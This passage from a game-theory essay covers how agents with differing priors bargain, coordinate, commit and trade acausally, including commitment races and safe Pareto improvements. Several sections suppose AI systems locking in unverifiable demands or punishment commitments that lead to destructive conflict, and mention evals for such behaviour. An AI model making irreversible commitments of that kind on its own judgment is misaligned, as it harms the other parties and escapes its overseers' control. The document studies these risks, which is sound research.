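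They settle once they are learning so slowly that waiting another date is no longer likely to change the other side's mind by enough to be worth 1% of the prize. This happens long before they agree about the odds. At date 13, the probabilities that each side assigns to making the next offer itself still add up to about 1.26. Their optimism would take until about date 584 to fall so low that it could never block a deal.

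If each party instead starts out as confident as someone who has won eight hundred of a thousand selections, the parties agree at once. Each still expects to make 80% of the offers, but neither hopes to persuade the other soon. Yildiz expects that a party whose opponent could still be persuaded would get better terms by holding its own beliefs more firmly, though he doesn't prove this. If he is right, bargainers have a reason to pretend their beliefs are firm, and their opponents have a reason to test them, which could cause further delays.

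A deadline can have a similar effect. Yildiz and Simsek proved, in a result Yildiz describes in his survey, that if each side is optimistic enough about its bargaining power at the deadline, they will wait until then to settle. This could explain why some lawsuits settle just before trial, though a deadline can also delay agreement for other reasons.

### Betting on a simulated war

A and B can avoid both the war and the wait by betting on something that costs less than a war. Suppose they can run a simulation that both trust to give each army its real chance of winning, and they agree not to fight and to give the whole prize to whoever wins the simulation. Each expects 0.8 × 100 = 80, which is 10 more than it expects from a war. This is also the Nash solution when the division can depend on the simulation, since the expected gains are equal and no other contract can raise one side's expectation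 without lowering the other's.

A more general result in Yıldız's *Bargaining over Risky Assets* supports the same conclusion. If the parties can arrange every Pareto-optimal allocation throughout the negotiation, immediate agreement is always one of the equilibrium outcomes, however optimistic they are. On this view, the dispute over the prize has no peaceful solution at 0.8 each only because the two sides were limited to fixed divisions.

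Litigants sometimes sign a similar agreement, called a high-low contract. The case goes to trial, but the defendant pays an agreed high sum if found liable and an agreed low sum if not. Yildiz cites work by Prescott, Spier and Yoon showing that such contracts can be optimal for litigants who are optimistic but dislike risk, because they can bet on the verdict without risking an extreme award. Unlike A and B, who use a simulation, they still have to pay for a trial.

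Both sides have to trust the simulation, but not completely. Each will sign if it thinks it has at least a 0.7 chance of winning the simulated war, because the contract is then worth at least the 70 it expects from a real war.

It is harder to make the loser keep the agreement. Suppose A loses and updates on the result. The defeat lowers its probability for X from 0.9 to about 0.56 and its chance of winning a real war to about 0.55. A now expects 44.7 from fighting and nothing from honouring the contract. They can't renegotiate a fixed division either, because B has become more confident and expects 76.3 from fighting, so satisfying both would take 121. Without an outside enforcer, an updating A attacks. An updateless A honours the contract if B would have refused to sign unless it predicted this, just as Bob gives up the red cake.

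The two sides need less enforcement if the simulation predicts the result of this particular war instead of just giving each side the right odds. A side that loses the simulation and then gives itself less than a 10% chance of winning would expect a loss from fighting, so it has no reason to attack. But A was initially 80% sure of winning. For a simulated defeat to lower that below 10%, A would have to believe that simulations match real results about 97% of the time.

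### What the parties can and cannot contract on

A contract can only depend on something that both sides will be able to check. de Clippel and colleagues study parties whose private information becomes public by the time they carry out their agreement. In their main example, a laptop maker and a chip supplier must divide a profit of $9 million, $12 million or $15 million, depending on whether each has new or old hardware. If they wait until this is known and then apply the Nash solution, the supplier gets a third of the profit. The supplier dislikes risk, so both could do better with a contract that evens out the supplier's payments.

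Several contracts would achieve this. One pays the supplier $4 million in every case, and another pays $4.5 million if its chip is new and $3.5 million if it is old. In the bargaining game that de Clippel and colleagues analyse, each side proposes a contract and then decides whether to insist on it. As the risk that insisting ends the talks becomes small, the efficient outcomes approach the second contract.

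An even split in every case is efficient for two equally risk-averse parties with a common prior, whatever that prior is. If their priors differ, some contract always gives both a higher expectation than the even split, because they can bet on the facts that will become public.

In the dispute over the prize, both sides can check the outcome of the simulation, but they may never be able to check whether A really has the stronger army. If A and B read the scouts' reports differently, they would have to tie the contract to the reports themselves, which both can count.

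A and B also can't use an ordinary contract to bet on X after both have learned that it is true, though updateless versions of them would still want to. B would give A a dollar now if A would have paid B more than 11 cents had Y been true, and A would accept this trade at any price below $9. But no court can make A pay in a world that didn't happen, and nobody can check whether A would have paid. Unless they signed the contract before the evidence came in, each has to rely on predicting what the other would have done, which is a form of acausal trade.

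### Agreeing on a procedure before seeing the data

Parties who want the same thing can still lose by waiting for the evidence before they bargain. Al-Najjar and Gary-Bobo consider groups of experts who must choose a medical treatment or a public policy. The experts all want the best result, but their priors differ. New data become public, and if the experts can't agree, the status quo continues.

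One of their examples fits A and B closely. Two new treatments are available. The first is worth +1 if X is true and −2 if Y is true, and the second is worth −2 under X and +1 under Y. The status quo is worth 0. A expects the first treatment to be worth 0.7, while B expects it to be worth −1.7. These expected values are reversed for the second treatment, so A favours the first and B favours the second. Before they choose, the coin that lands heads with probability 0.8 under X and 0.2 under Y is tossed three times.

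If A and B agree on a procedure before the tosses, they get equal weights because their bargaining positions are equal. They use the first treatment when the evidence favours X by more than two to one, and the second when it favours Y by more than two to one. A single extra head favours X by four to one, so they follow the majority of the tosses. If they bargain after the tosses instead, each can insist on the status quo. B accepts the first treatment only if its own odds for X are above 2, which requires a lead of at least three heads. Likewise, A accepts the second treatment only if tails lead by at least three.

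Suppose X is true. The majority of three tosses is heads 89.6% of the time, so the procedure is worth

0.896 × 1 − 0.104 × 2 = 0.688

Without it, they adopt a new treatment only after three heads or three tails, which have probabilities of 0.512 and 0.008, and the result is

0.512 × 1 − 0.008 × 2 = 0.496

By symmetry, the figures are the same if Y is true, so bargaining after the tosses is worse whichever hypothesis is true. If only one toss were available, the agents would get 0.4 with a procedure and nothing without one.

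The loss comes from how the Nash solution assigns weights. When the experts bargain before seeing the evidence, the evidence shifts the weights towards whoever predicted it better, as in Critch and Russell's theorem. When they bargain afterwards, the weights don't depend on who predicted it better. The sceptic expects the least from a change and gets the most weight, so the group responds too weakly to the evidence.

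Al-Najjar and Gary-Bobo prove that this happens generally when there are two possible states of the world, the data are informative, the experts disagree, and the set of possible results has a smooth, curved boundary. Some procedure then does better in both states than bargaining after the data. With more than two states, they prove a weaker result for two experts. If the experts' predictions of the data differ enough, both can expect to do better, each by their own prior, by bargaining before they see the data. The loss from waiting disappears if the data settle the question completely, and it is largest if the experts are certain of opposite hypotheses, since nothing can then move them from the status quo. These theorems concern idealised bargainers, but Al-Najjar and Gary-Bobo point out that journals and government agencies increasingly require researchers to commit to an analysis plan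 before they see their data.

Mongin's objection to spurious unanimity applies to the cake bet but not to this gain. A and B's procedure is better than late bargaining under both X and Y, so it is better under every shared prior.

Two updateless experts might get the benefit of the procedure even if they first meet after the tosses. Suppose there are two heads and one tail. An updating B expects the first treatment to be worth about −1.08 and vetoes it. An updateless B can accept it if B believes that accepting now means A would have accepted the second treatment after two tails and one head, and that refusing now means A would have refused it. Under B's prior, the exchange raises the expected result from 0.496 to 0.688. If A would have accepted the second treatment regardless of B's choice, B does better by refusing the first.

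## Coordination and commitment without shared expectations

A and B can lose by having different priors even if they want exactly the same thing. Suppose each must travel to one of two sites, and they can't talk or sign anything first. If X is true and both go to site 1, each gets a prize of 1. If Y is true, they get the same prize for both going to site 2. Otherwise, they get nothing.

### Meeting at the right site

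Under A's prior, meeting at site 1 is worth 0.9 and meeting at site 2 is worth 0.1. For B, the values are reversed. If each agent goes to the site that its own prior favours, they go to different sites and get nothing, whether X or Y is true. Under either prior, meeting at either site would have been better.

Each agent's best choice also depends on what it expects the other to do. If A thinks B will go to site 1 with probability b, then site 1 is worth 0.9b to A and site 2 is worth 0.1(1 − b), so A goes to site 1 unless it is more than 90% sure that B will be at site 2. Knowing each other's priors doesn't help much. A may give way because it knows B prefers site 2, but B may give way for the same reason, and then they still end up at different sites. They could also both randomise, with A going to site 1 90% of the time and B 10% of the time, which leaves neither with a reason to change.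 Each then expects only 0.09, which is less than the 0.1 it would get by giving way to a partner who was certain to go to its own preferred site.

Evidence removes most of the clash. Suppose both agents watch tosses of the coin from the earlier examples, and each then goes to the site its posterior favours. If heads leads by two, B's odds for X are 16/9, so B joins A at site 1. If tails leads by two, A joins B at site 2. They clash only if neither heads nor tails leads by at least two.

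| Tosses both have seen | Meet at the right site | Go to different sites | Meet at the wrong site |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0% | 100% | 0% |
| 2 | 64% | 32% | 4% |
| 4 | 81.9% | 15.4% | 2.7% |
| 10 | 96.7% | 2.6% | 0.6% |

Even if the two agents each watch ten tosses of their own, they meet at the right site 96.1% of the time, because both are probably right about the coin.

All this is also true of updateless agents, because the payoff after any run of tosses depends only on where the two agents go after that run.

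The agents' preferences conflict again if the payoff depends on what they would have done in another history. Suppose A and B have both learned for certain that X is true. Site 1 still pays 1 if both go there. Site 2 now pays nothing, but if Y had been true, a reliable predictor would have paid each of them 1 if it predicted that both would go to site 2 after learning X. Under their priors, meeting at site 1 is worth 0.9 to A and 0.1 to B, and meeting at site 2 is worth 0.1 to A and 0.9 to B. These are the same values as in the original problem, and no further evidence can change them. If A and B updated, they would both go to site 1 and collect the prize.

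### Two drivers who each expect the other to yield

In the game of Chicken, two drivers speed towards each other, and each can yield or go straight. The first number in each cell is A's payoff and the second is B's.

| | B yields | B goes straight |
|---|---|---|
| A yields | 0, 0 | −5, 5 |
| A goes straight | 5, −5 | −20, −20 |

If A thinks B will yield with probability p, going straight is worth 5p − 20(1 − p) and yielding is worth −5(1 − p). Going straight is better when p is above 0.75.

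Let X be the hypothesis that local custom gives A the right of way, and Y the hypothesis that it gives B the right of way. A assigns probability 0.9 to X, and B assigns probability 0.9 to Y. If each is sure that the other will follow the custom, each expects the other to yield with probability 0.9. For each of them, going straight then has an expected payoff of 2.5, and yielding has an expected payoff of −0.5. So both go straight and each loses 20, although neither miscalculated.

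Drivers who share a prior can't do this very often. To see why, suppose a traffic light privately signals to each driver what to do. The signals form a *correlated equilibrium* if each driver does best by obeying, whatever signal it gets, as long as the other obeys too. One example is a light that uses a fair coin toss to choose which driver goes and which yields.

The drivers don't need a real traffic light. Aumann (1987), in *Correlated Equilibrium as an Expression of Bayesian Rationality*, proves that if players share a prior, and it is common knowledge that each does what is best given its information, then the probabilities of their joint actions are a correlated equilibrium. The state of the world can replace the light because a full description of it includes what each driver does. Each driver knows its own action, which serves as its instruction.

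Aumann's conditions, applied to the payoffs above, limit how often the drivers collide. Under the shared prior, let c be the probability that both go straight, a the probability that only A does, and b the probability that only B does. When A goes straight, it must be at least 75% sure that B is yielding, so a is at least 3c. By the same reasoning, b is at least 3c. The three probabilities add up to at most 1, so 7c is at most 1, and the drivers collide at most one time in seven.

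| Situation | Chance of a collision | Average payoff to each |
|---|---|---|
| A light sends one driver and stops the other | 0 | 0 |
| Each independently goes straight one time in four | 1/16 | −1.25 |
| The worst correlated equilibrium | 1/7 | −2.86 |
| Each expects the other to yield with probability 0.9 | Certain | −20 |

If the priors differ, the argument fails at the step that adds the two conditions. The a and c in A's condition are A's probabilities, while the b and c in B's condition are B's. One agent's probabilities don't constrain the other's, so nothing follows from the sum.

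Aumann finds that letting players have different priors rules out very little. If neither player has an action that is never better than another and sometimes worse, each can expect almost the highest payoff in the game. In Chicken, for example, both drivers can be nearly sure of getting 5. Aumann also describes a game in which one player always wins what the other loses. The first player wins 1 with perfect play, but if the players' priors differ, both can expect to win 3.

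Brandenburger and Dekel (1987) prove, in *Rationalizability and Correlated Equilibria*, that the payoffs players can expect from rationalizable actions are the same as those they can expect in an equilibrium where their priors may differ. An action is *rationalizable* if it is a best reply to some belief that the other player will choose only actions that are best replies to beliefs of the same kind, and so on without end.

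Both actions in Chicken are rationalizable. A goes straight because it expects B to yield, and it expects B to yield because it thinks B expects A to go straight. B reasons the same way about A. Each chain of beliefs is consistent at every level, yet the drivers are certain to collide. Common knowledge that both are rational doesn't prevent this.

Brandenburger and Dekel also require each player to act well in situations to which its prior gave no probability. An updateless agent has no reason to meet that requirement, since those situations contribute nothing to its expected utility. In an example they give, Row learns which of two states is true and Column doesn't. Row has a good action and a bad one, and the good one always gives it a higher payoff. Row's prior is certain of state 1, while Column thinks the states equally likely. If Row's strategy is to choose the bad action in state 2,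 Column protects itself with a move that happens to raise Row's payoff from 1 to 3. Row therefore benefits from a plan to act badly in a state it thinks impossible. An updateless Row would carry out the plan if state 2 turned out to be true.

### Whether to expect a common prior

Aumann defends the common prior partly by noting that people ask experts for probabilities but not for advice on what to like, a point Gilboa and colleagues also make. He also thinks people who have always had exactly the same information have no rational basis for different probabilities. If priors are degrees of caring, as Dai reads them, then A and B didn't have identical goals in the two-site problem, since A would care mostly about the prize under X.

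Nau and McCardle (1990), in *Coherent Behavior in Noncooperative Games*, support correlated equilibrium with a weaker assumption than a common prior. A standard requirement on one person's probabilities is that nobody should be able to make a sure profit by combining bets with that person. Nau and McCardle extend this requirement to all the players together.

The colliding drivers fail this kind of test. A plans to go straight, so it would accept a low price for a ticket that pays $1 if A yields. B thinks A is 90% likely to yield and would pay up to 90 cents for that ticket, so a dealer who buys from A and sells to B is sure to profit. But Alice and Bob would give a dealer the same opportunity with their bet on the cake, and each would still think they had made a good bet. The requirement therefore imposes much of what a common prior would, and agents with different priors have no obvious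 reason to accept it.

### Learning from repeated play

Agents who interact repeatedly can learn what to expect from each other. *Rational Learning Leads to Nash Equilibrium* (Kalai and Lehrer, 1993) considers players who repeat a game forever, each starting with its own beliefs about the others' strategies. If those beliefs are compatible with the strategies the others actually use, each player eventually learns to predict future play accurately by updating. Since each player maximises its own payoff, play approaches a Nash equilibrium, in which each strategy is a best reply to the others.

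This is merging of opinions, except that it compares a player's belief with how the game actually goes. The players don't need the same prior, as long as none of them rules out what the others will do.

That condition is harder to meet than it sounds. Suppose each driver thinks the other yields at some fixed but unknown rate, with the confidence of someone who has seen nine yields in ten encounters. Each does what looks best for the current round. After three collisions, each puts the other's chance of yielding at 9/13, or about 69%, so both yield in the fourth round. Three rounds of yielding bring the estimate back to 75%, and they collide again. From then on they collide every fourth round and lose an average of 5 per round, as much as a driver who always gave way while the other went ahead.

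Neither agent learned the pattern because each was sure that the other moved at random at a fixed rate, which gave the pattern zero probability. If A had been as confident as someone who had seen B yield in ninety of a hundred encounters, B would have given way after three collisions. A would have kept going straight, so B would have kept yielding, and they would never have collided again.

Updateless drivers can also learn from experience this way, as long as the other driver reacts only to moves it has seen. What A does after a given history then affects only the rounds that follow that history.

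Learning stops helping if the other driver can predict policies. Suppose X now means that the other driver reads A's policy, gives way to someone who would never yield, and goes straight against anyone else. Under Y, it goes straight whatever A's policy is. Never yielding is worth

with prior 0.9 on X: 0.9 × 5 − 0.1 × 20 = 2.5 per round

with prior 0.1 on X: 0.1 × 5 − 0.9 × 20 = −17.5 per round

An agent that yields loses 5 per round under either hypothesis, so it never yields if its prior on X is above 0.6. One collision proves that X is false. An updating agent would yield from then on, but an updateless agent with a prior of 0.9 keeps going straight because, if X were true, its willingness to do so after a collision would have made the other driver yield. If two such agents meet, they collide in every round, and both know this after the first collision.

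*An Extension of Aumann's Approach for Reducing Game Theory* uses a model like Aumann's for drivers who are partly transparent to each other. Updateless drivers can exploit updating ones if they are transparent in the right way. When two updateless drivers meet, the model allows many outcomes.

### Commitment races

The drivers may also have no chance to learn, because one commits first. In *The "Commitment Races" problem*, Kokotajlo (2019) attributes such races to agents that choose only by expected consequences and don't care how the situation came about. Such an agent will threaten anyone who is likely to give in, and will give in to anyone whose threat is credible. If two of them play Chicken, the first to throw its steering wheel out of the window wins. If both do so before seeing what the other has done, they crash.

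Whether an agent commits "first" depends on how much it has learned about the other's commitments when it makes its own, not on clock time. It can learn about them just by thinking. An agent that works out that its opponent will never yield is in the same position as a driver in a game of Chicken who sees the other driver throw out the steering wheel. Each agent therefore has a reason to commit before thinking much, even though both would do better if they thought longer before committing.

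The same problem arises when agents divide a resource. *CLR's Safe Pareto Improvements Research Agenda* describes two AIs that can each lock a successor into demanding 60% of a resource, with a delay before the other can verify it. Suppose that they split the resource evenly if neither commits, that an AI without a commitment accepts the remaining 40% if the other has committed, and that they fight and get nothing if both commit. If an AI assigns probability q to the other not having committed, committing is worth 60q and waiting is worth 50q + 40(1 − q), so committing is better when q is above 0.8. Two AIs that each think the other is 90% likely to have waited will therefore both commit, and both will get nothing.

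Agents who commit only to resisting bullies can have the same problem. In Kokotajlo's example, two AIs each commit to heavily punishing anyone who demands more than a fair share. One measures fairness by the Nash solution and the other by the Kalai–Smorodinsky solution, which gives each party the same fraction of the most it could hope for. They go to war when they meet many years later.

These standards can disagree even in ordinary problems. Suppose that A and B are dividing $100, that neither gets anything without a deal, and that B has no use for more than $50. The Nash solution gives each of them $50. The Kalai–Smorodinsky solution divides the money in proportion to the most each could gain, which is $100 for A and $50 for B, so A gets $66.67 and B gets $33.33. If each insists on the standard that favours it, their demands total $116.67.

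One objection is that an intelligent agent would see the crash coming and choose a better commitment. Kokotajlo replies that the agent faces pressure to commit before it has become wise enough to choose well, though he isn't certain this is a big problem. When he first learned about updatelessness, he resolved to be updateless from then on, and he is now glad he couldn't actually commit to anything.

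### The dispute between Soto and Yudkowsky

Becoming updateless is like making many commitments at once, all chosen by the prior the agent has at the time. Martín Soto argues that this makes coordination harder. In the game of Chicken, a driver who yields whenever the other car goes straight will never crash, but lets the other driver control what it does. A driver who ignores the other car can't be controlled this way, but might crash. An agent has to decide which of its actions will depend on which information, and Soto argues that no rule settles this for every prior. Agents with different priors will choose different policies and may collide.

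Soto argues that an agent can't solve the problem by learning everything and then ignoring whatever it would have been better not to know, because the same problem arises in deciding what to ignore. If that decision depends on the information, an opponent can exploit the dependence. Otherwise, the agent is still deciding from its prior.

Eliezer Yudkowsky, who helped develop decision theories of this kind, objected that Soto had described updatelessness as fear of information. He argued that an updateless agent responds to new information as its past self would have wanted. It has to stay ignorant only if another agent punishes it for knowing something, and that agent should lose by doing so.

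Yudkowsky is right about the definition of updateless agents, which need not avoid information, and Soto accepted the point, saying that he had caricatured them for the sake of illustration. The correction doesn't prevent the collision, though, because Soto's argument requires only that the agents disagree about when to act on information. The agent that gave a 0.9 probability to facing a predictor can watch the other car all the way to the crash and still go straight, because its prior favours a policy that doesn't respond to what it sees. An agent whose prior on X was below 0.6 would have chosen otherwise.

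Yudkowsky and Soto disagree about whether very intelligent agents will have priors that lead them to compatible policies. Yudkowsky expects them to be clever enough to avoid the waste that incompatible policies cause. Soto answers that intelligence helps most with tasks whose difficulty stays fixed. Beating a human at Go gets easier as a player improves, but beating a copy of itself doesn't, and he thinks bargaining with an equally capable agent is more like playing a copy. Better reasoning gives both sides new ways to cooperate, but also new ways to take a little more. Soto puts the chance that superintelligences will easily avoid commitment races below 50%. Neither he nor Yudkowsky has a model that would produce such a number, so their disagreement is best read as one about where the burden of proof lies.

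Another participant in the debate suggested a way to discourage bullies. When the other driver has committed to going straight, a driver can also go straight, just often enough that the other driver gains nothing from the commitment. With the payoffs above, doing this one time in five reduces the committed driver's expected payoff to zero, the same as if both had yielded. The driver who resists loses an average of 8 per encounter, instead of the 5 it would lose by always yielding.

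The threat deters a bully only if the bully's prior gives enough weight to resistance before it commits. If the bully thinks the other driver is 90% likely to yield no matter what, committing still has an expected payoff of 2.5, even if the other driver always goes straight in the remaining 10% of cases.

### Reading each other's source code

Agents that run on computers may be able to inspect each other's programs. In 2014 Mihaly Barasz and colleagues studied this in the prisoner's dilemma, a game in which each player does better by defecting whatever the other does, although both prefer mutual cooperation to mutual defection. They considered a program that cooperates if it can prove that its opponent will cooperate with it, and otherwise defects.

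Two such programs cooperate rather than wait for each other forever. The proof uses a theorem of the logician Martin Löb. If a formal system can prove "if S is provable, then S is true" for some statement S, it can also prove S. Here, S is "both programs cooperate".

- If the statement is provable, each program can find a proof that the other cooperates, so each cooperates and the statement is true.
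- The programs' formal system can check that reasoning, so it can prove "if this statement is provable, then it is true".
- By Löb's theorem, it can therefore prove that both programs cooperate, and each program finds the proof and cooperates.

The programs needn't be copies of each other, and the argument doesn't use probabilities, so A and B could cooperate this way despite their different priors. They must be able to read each other's code, be confident that the code shown is the code that will run, have enough time to find the proof, and accept the same rules of proof.

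The agents also have to agree on what to cooperate on. In the prisoner's dilemma, mutual cooperation is the natural target. In the two-site problem, A's program might look for a proof that both will go to site 1, and B's for a proof that both will go to site 2. They would then fail to coordinate even if each could read the other's code perfectly. If both used a public coin toss to choose the site, each would expect 0.5 under its own prior, far more than it gets from a clash, but both programs would have to specify that procedure. Agreeing on a procedure raises the same bargaining problem as agreeing on weights, and an agent that fears losing its bargaining position may not want to read the other's code before it commits.

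Soto thinks agreements of this kind are among the likelier ways for very capable agents to coordinate. They work if all parties start out confident enough that the others will do their part, or feel safe enough to keep thinking until they become that confident.

Programs can also have a fallback for when their targets don't match. Suppose A proposes the split of $66.67 for itself and $33.33 for B, and B thinks $50 each is fair. B can accept A's offer slightly less than 75% of the time. A then expects a little under $50, so it gains nothing by asking for more than B thinks is fair, and they still usually reach a deal. B doesn't have to share A's idea of fairness, but A has to be able to predict B's policy and care about the result. Soto objects that A might have a policy of punishing any standard that differs too much from its own.

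A different proposal is to make every commitment provisional for a fixed period. When the period ends, each agent decides whether to make its commitment binding or withdraw it, and that decision can depend on what the others decided. Two AIs that had both demanded 60% would discover the conflict before either demand became binding. But everyone must accept the rule before making any commitments, and must be able to see the commitments while they are still provisional. The delay can also start a new race over who makes the final decision first.

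### Making a collision cost less

A *safe Pareto improvement* reduces the harm from a disagreement without resolving it. DiGiovanni's *Safe Pareto Improvements Research Agenda* defines it as a change to the parties' bargaining strategies that makes all of them better off, whatever their original strategies were. Center on Long-Term Risk's *Surrogate goals and safe Pareto improvements* traces the idea to Caspar Oesterheld's unpublished 2016 work on what Tobias Baumann later named surrogate goals. An agent with a surrogate goal treats something it doesn't otherwise care about as if it were valuable, so that threats target that thing and do less harm if carried out. Oesterheld and Vincent Conitzer published a more general theory in 2022.

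In Chicken, the drivers could agree that whenever both would have gone straight, they will stop short and each forfeit 8 instead of crashing and losing 20. They must otherwise drive as they would have without the agreement. Every other outcome stays the same, so neither can end up worse off. By A's prior, the agreement raises the value of going straight from 2.5 to 3.7, because A thinks there is a 10% chance of saving 12. B expects the same gain. In fact, both go straight and each loses 8.

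The agreement doesn't require A and B to share a prior, agree about who should yield, or even think a collision is likely. An agent that is certain the other will yield expects neither gain nor loss from the agreement.

The hard part is keeping the drivers' behaviour the same. If they treated the cost of a collision as 8, going straight would be the better choice whenever the other driver was more than 37.5% likely to yield, instead of 75%. They would go straight more often, and an agent that had relied on the danger of a crash to deter others would lose by signing. Each must therefore be able to verify that the other will keep choosing as if a collision cost 20. They also have to agree on the forfeit and trust each other to pay it.

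The remedy does not help with the two-site problem, because A and B are not threatening each other and there is no damage to reduce. DiGiovanni also warns that agents may not adopt safe Pareto improvements even when these are available. AIs, or the people who oversee them, might first make commitments incompatible with such an improvement, or weaken the other side's reasons to agree to it.

DiGiovanni (2026), in *Evals for “SPI-incompatible” behavior and reasoning*, describes how to test current AI models for this kind of obstacle, including which behaviour should count as clearly bad. Current language models are not built to be updateless, so such a test measures the bargaining habits they acquired in training. Two models that learned from much of the same text may also coordinate because they share expectations, in which case their success would be poor evidence about agents like A and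 B.

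## Acausal trade when the parties weigh possible worlds differently

In *acausal trade*, two agents that can't affect each other each do something the other wants, because each predicts that the other will do the same. Neither ever sees the result of the trade. They might be too far apart for light to travel between them, or in two possible worlds of which only one is real. A and B can trade this way despite their different priors, but the trade has to benefit them much more than it would need to if their priors were the same.

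### Trading without contact

Suppose A lives in X and B lives in Y, and each controls the resources of its own world only. A wants libraries to exist and B wants gardens to exist, and both care about what happens in either world. A can plant gardens in X, and B can build libraries in Y. A reasons as follows:

1. A works out what kinds of agents might live in Y, what they want and what they can do. It concludes that B wants gardens and could build libraries.
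2. A predicts how B's choice depends on its own. B is modelling A too, so B may build libraries only if it predicts that A plants gardens.
3. A compares its policies. If planting gardens in X makes libraries in Y likely enough, A plants them.

B goes through the same steps. Each agent does for the other what Omega does in the counterfactual mugging.

The second step is circular, because A's prediction of B depends on B's prediction of A. Programs that can read each other's code can get around this by searching for proofs about each other. Treutlein (2023), in *Modeling evidential cooperation in large worlds*, describes acausal trade more generally as agents negotiating and enforcing a deal by simulating each other, and thinks that probably only superhuman AI could do this. An agent can't work out what its choice implies about the other agent before choosing, because the other agent is predicting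 the whole process. For example, if A commits to ignoring unfavourable terms, that commitment changes the prediction of B that A was supposed to start from. Agents that never meet can therefore still get into a commitment race.

### Two places where beliefs matter

Let x be what A gives up in X, and y what B gives up in Y. Each unit of cost to the giver brings the other party g units of benefit. Let q be how much likelier A thinks B is to give if A's policy is to give than if it isn't. Under A's prior, giving is worth

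0.1 × q × g × y − 0.9 × x

The 0.1 is the weight A gives to B's world, Y, and q is A's confidence that B will reciprocate. A low value of either can stop the trade. If A thinks B will build libraries whatever A does, q is zero and A keeps its resources, however likely it thinks Y is. If A is sure that B will reciprocate but gives Y almost no weight, A also refuses.

The 0.1 that A assigns to Y can be a belief about Y or a measure of how much A cares about Y, and A's choices are the same either way. We can't treat q as a measure of caring, because it describes how B's decision depends on A's. A can learn more about q by studying how agents like B reason, and its policy can depend on what it finds, but nothing it finds will change the prior it uses to weigh X against Y.

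### How much a trade has to offer

Suppose for now that each party is sure the other will reciprocate, so q is 1. A gains if 0.1 × g × y is more than 0.9 × x, so B has to give more than 9/g units for each unit that A gives. B gains if 0.1 × g × x is more than 0.9 × y, so B has to give less than g/9 units for each of A's. An exchange rate that suits both exists only if 9/g is less than g/9, which requires g to be above 9.

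The general condition has the same form. If A's prior odds for X are o_A and B's are o_B, both accept any rate y/x that satisfies

o_A ÷ g < y/x < g × o_B

and there is such a rate only if

g² > o_A ÷ o_B

The right-hand side is the prior odds ratio.

| A's prior on X | B's prior on X | Prior odds ratio | A trade is possible if |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 1 | g is above 1 |
| 0.9 | 0.9 | 1 | g is above 1 |
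| 0.9 | 0.1 | 81 | g is above 9 |
| 0.1 | 0.9 | 1/81 | g is above 1/9 |

With a common prior, both parties can gain from trade whenever g is above 1, even if they think one world is much likelier than the other. Suppose both assign X a probability of 0.9 and g is 2, so each unit given is worth 2 to the recipient. Because Y is less likely, B can give 10 units there for each unit that A gives in X. A's expected gain is then 0.1 × 20 − 0.9 = 1.1, and B's is 0.9 × 2 − 0.1 × 10 = 0.8.

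Different priors helped Alice and Bob bet on the cake, but here they hinder trade. A already controls X, which it thinks likely, and B likewise controls Y. They therefore start with the bet they would have wanted to make, and trading would undo part of it. When g is 5, they refuse to trade, even though under any shared prior a trade at a suitable rate of exchange would benefit both.

In the last row of the table, each party thinks the other's world is nine times likelier than its own, so each will give up a unit in its own world for much less than a unit in the other's. Suppose g is 0.2 and each gives one unit. A expects to gain 0.9 × 0.2 − 0.1 = 0.08, and so does B. But if X is true, A loses 1 and B gains 0.2, and if Y is true, B loses 1 and A gains 0.2, so the trade wastes resources in both worlds. No shared prior would make both parties want this trade, so it fails the no-betting criterion.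 A trade at g = 10 passes, because at a shared prior of one half each would expect to gain 4.5 for each unit given.

Doubts about reciprocity raise the threshold further. If the two parties' values of q are q_A and q_B, the condition becomes

g² × q_A × q_B > o_A ÷ o_B

So if A and B each put q at one half, g has to be above 18.

### Evidence that both have seen

Now suppose neither party yet knows which world is real. A will control the resources if X is true, and B will control them if Y is true. Both watch the same tosses of the coin from the earlier examples, update on them, and then commit to a trade.

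The tosses multiply both parties' odds by the same likelihood ratio, L. Both ends of the acceptable range move by that factor:

L × o_A ÷ g < y/x < g × L × o_B

L cancels when we compare the two ends of the range, so g still has to be above 9. Shared evidence can't make a trade possible if the priors ruled it out, or rule out a trade that the priors allowed. It only changes the exchange rate. The table gives the range for g = 10.

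| Lead of heads over tails | Likelihood ratio | Units B must give for each unit from A |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 0.9 to 1.11 |
| 1 | 4 | 3.6 to 4.4 |
| 3 | 64 | 58 to 71 |
| 6 | 4,096 | 3,686 to 4,551 |

After eight heads in ten tosses, both A and B think X is much more likely than before. A now expects to make its sacrifice, so it wants far more in return. B is willing to promise far more because it hardly expects to have to deliver.

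However, B can promise only the resources it would have. If B would control 1,000 units in Y, the most it could get from A in exchange is about a quarter of a unit. If the smallest garden takes one unit of A's resources, there is no trade, even though g has not fallen. Each further head multiplies the amount B must offer per unit by four, so with enough evidence even a party with enormous resources will be unable to offer enough.

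Updateless parties can avoid the rising exchange rate by trading across different histories. A can plant gardens in X after runs like eight heads and two tails, and B can build libraries in Y after runs like eight tails and two heads. These runs are equally probable in their respective worlds, so the exchange rate stays between 0.9 and 1.11. Parties that have updated on a run of mostly heads can't do this, because they know the run of mostly tails didn't happen.

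At the extreme, an agent that has updated fully on living in X gives Y no weight. Its odds for X are infinite, so no value of g is large enough to make it trade. If A and B are updating agents and each knows for certain where it lives, both keep their resources, for the same reason that an updating agent refuses to pay Omega.

### When both worlds are real

Updating agents can still trade if A's and B's worlds are distant parts of one very large universe, because learning where you live then tells you little about whether others exist. *Evidential cooperation in large worlds* (ECL), which Caspar Oesterheld proposed in 2017, relies on this possibility. The account here follows Treutlein.

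The argument for evidential cooperation in large worlds (ECL) starts from two copies of a program that play the prisoner's dilemma. Neither affects the other, but each can be nearly certain that the other will choose as it does, so cooperating is evidence that the other cooperates. A large enough universe probably contains many civilisations that reason similarly to us but have different goals. If each accepts a small loss to promote the others' goals, it gets evidence that the others do too, and all of them can end up better off. This requires a decision theory that counts such evidence, as evidential decision theory does. Treutlein treats ECL as a special case of acausal trade in which similar ways of thinking take the place of simulation, so humans might be able to take part.

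In Treutlein's model, each player is a universe with one civilisation, and a player's *type* consists of its goals and circumstances. All players share a prior over types. Each then learns its own type, updates on it, and uses the resulting probabilities for everyone else's. Write p(s given t) for the probability that a player of type t gives to any other player being of type s. If there are many players, a compromise benefits type t when

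the sum over other types s of p(s given t) × (what t gains when an s-player compromises)

is larger than

p(t given t) × (what t loses when a t-player compromises)

When a civilisation makes a sacrifice in an acausal trade, most of the loss to its goals comes from other civilisations with the same goals, which will decide alike and so make the same sacrifice. What it gives up in its own universe barely counts, since there are so many other universes.

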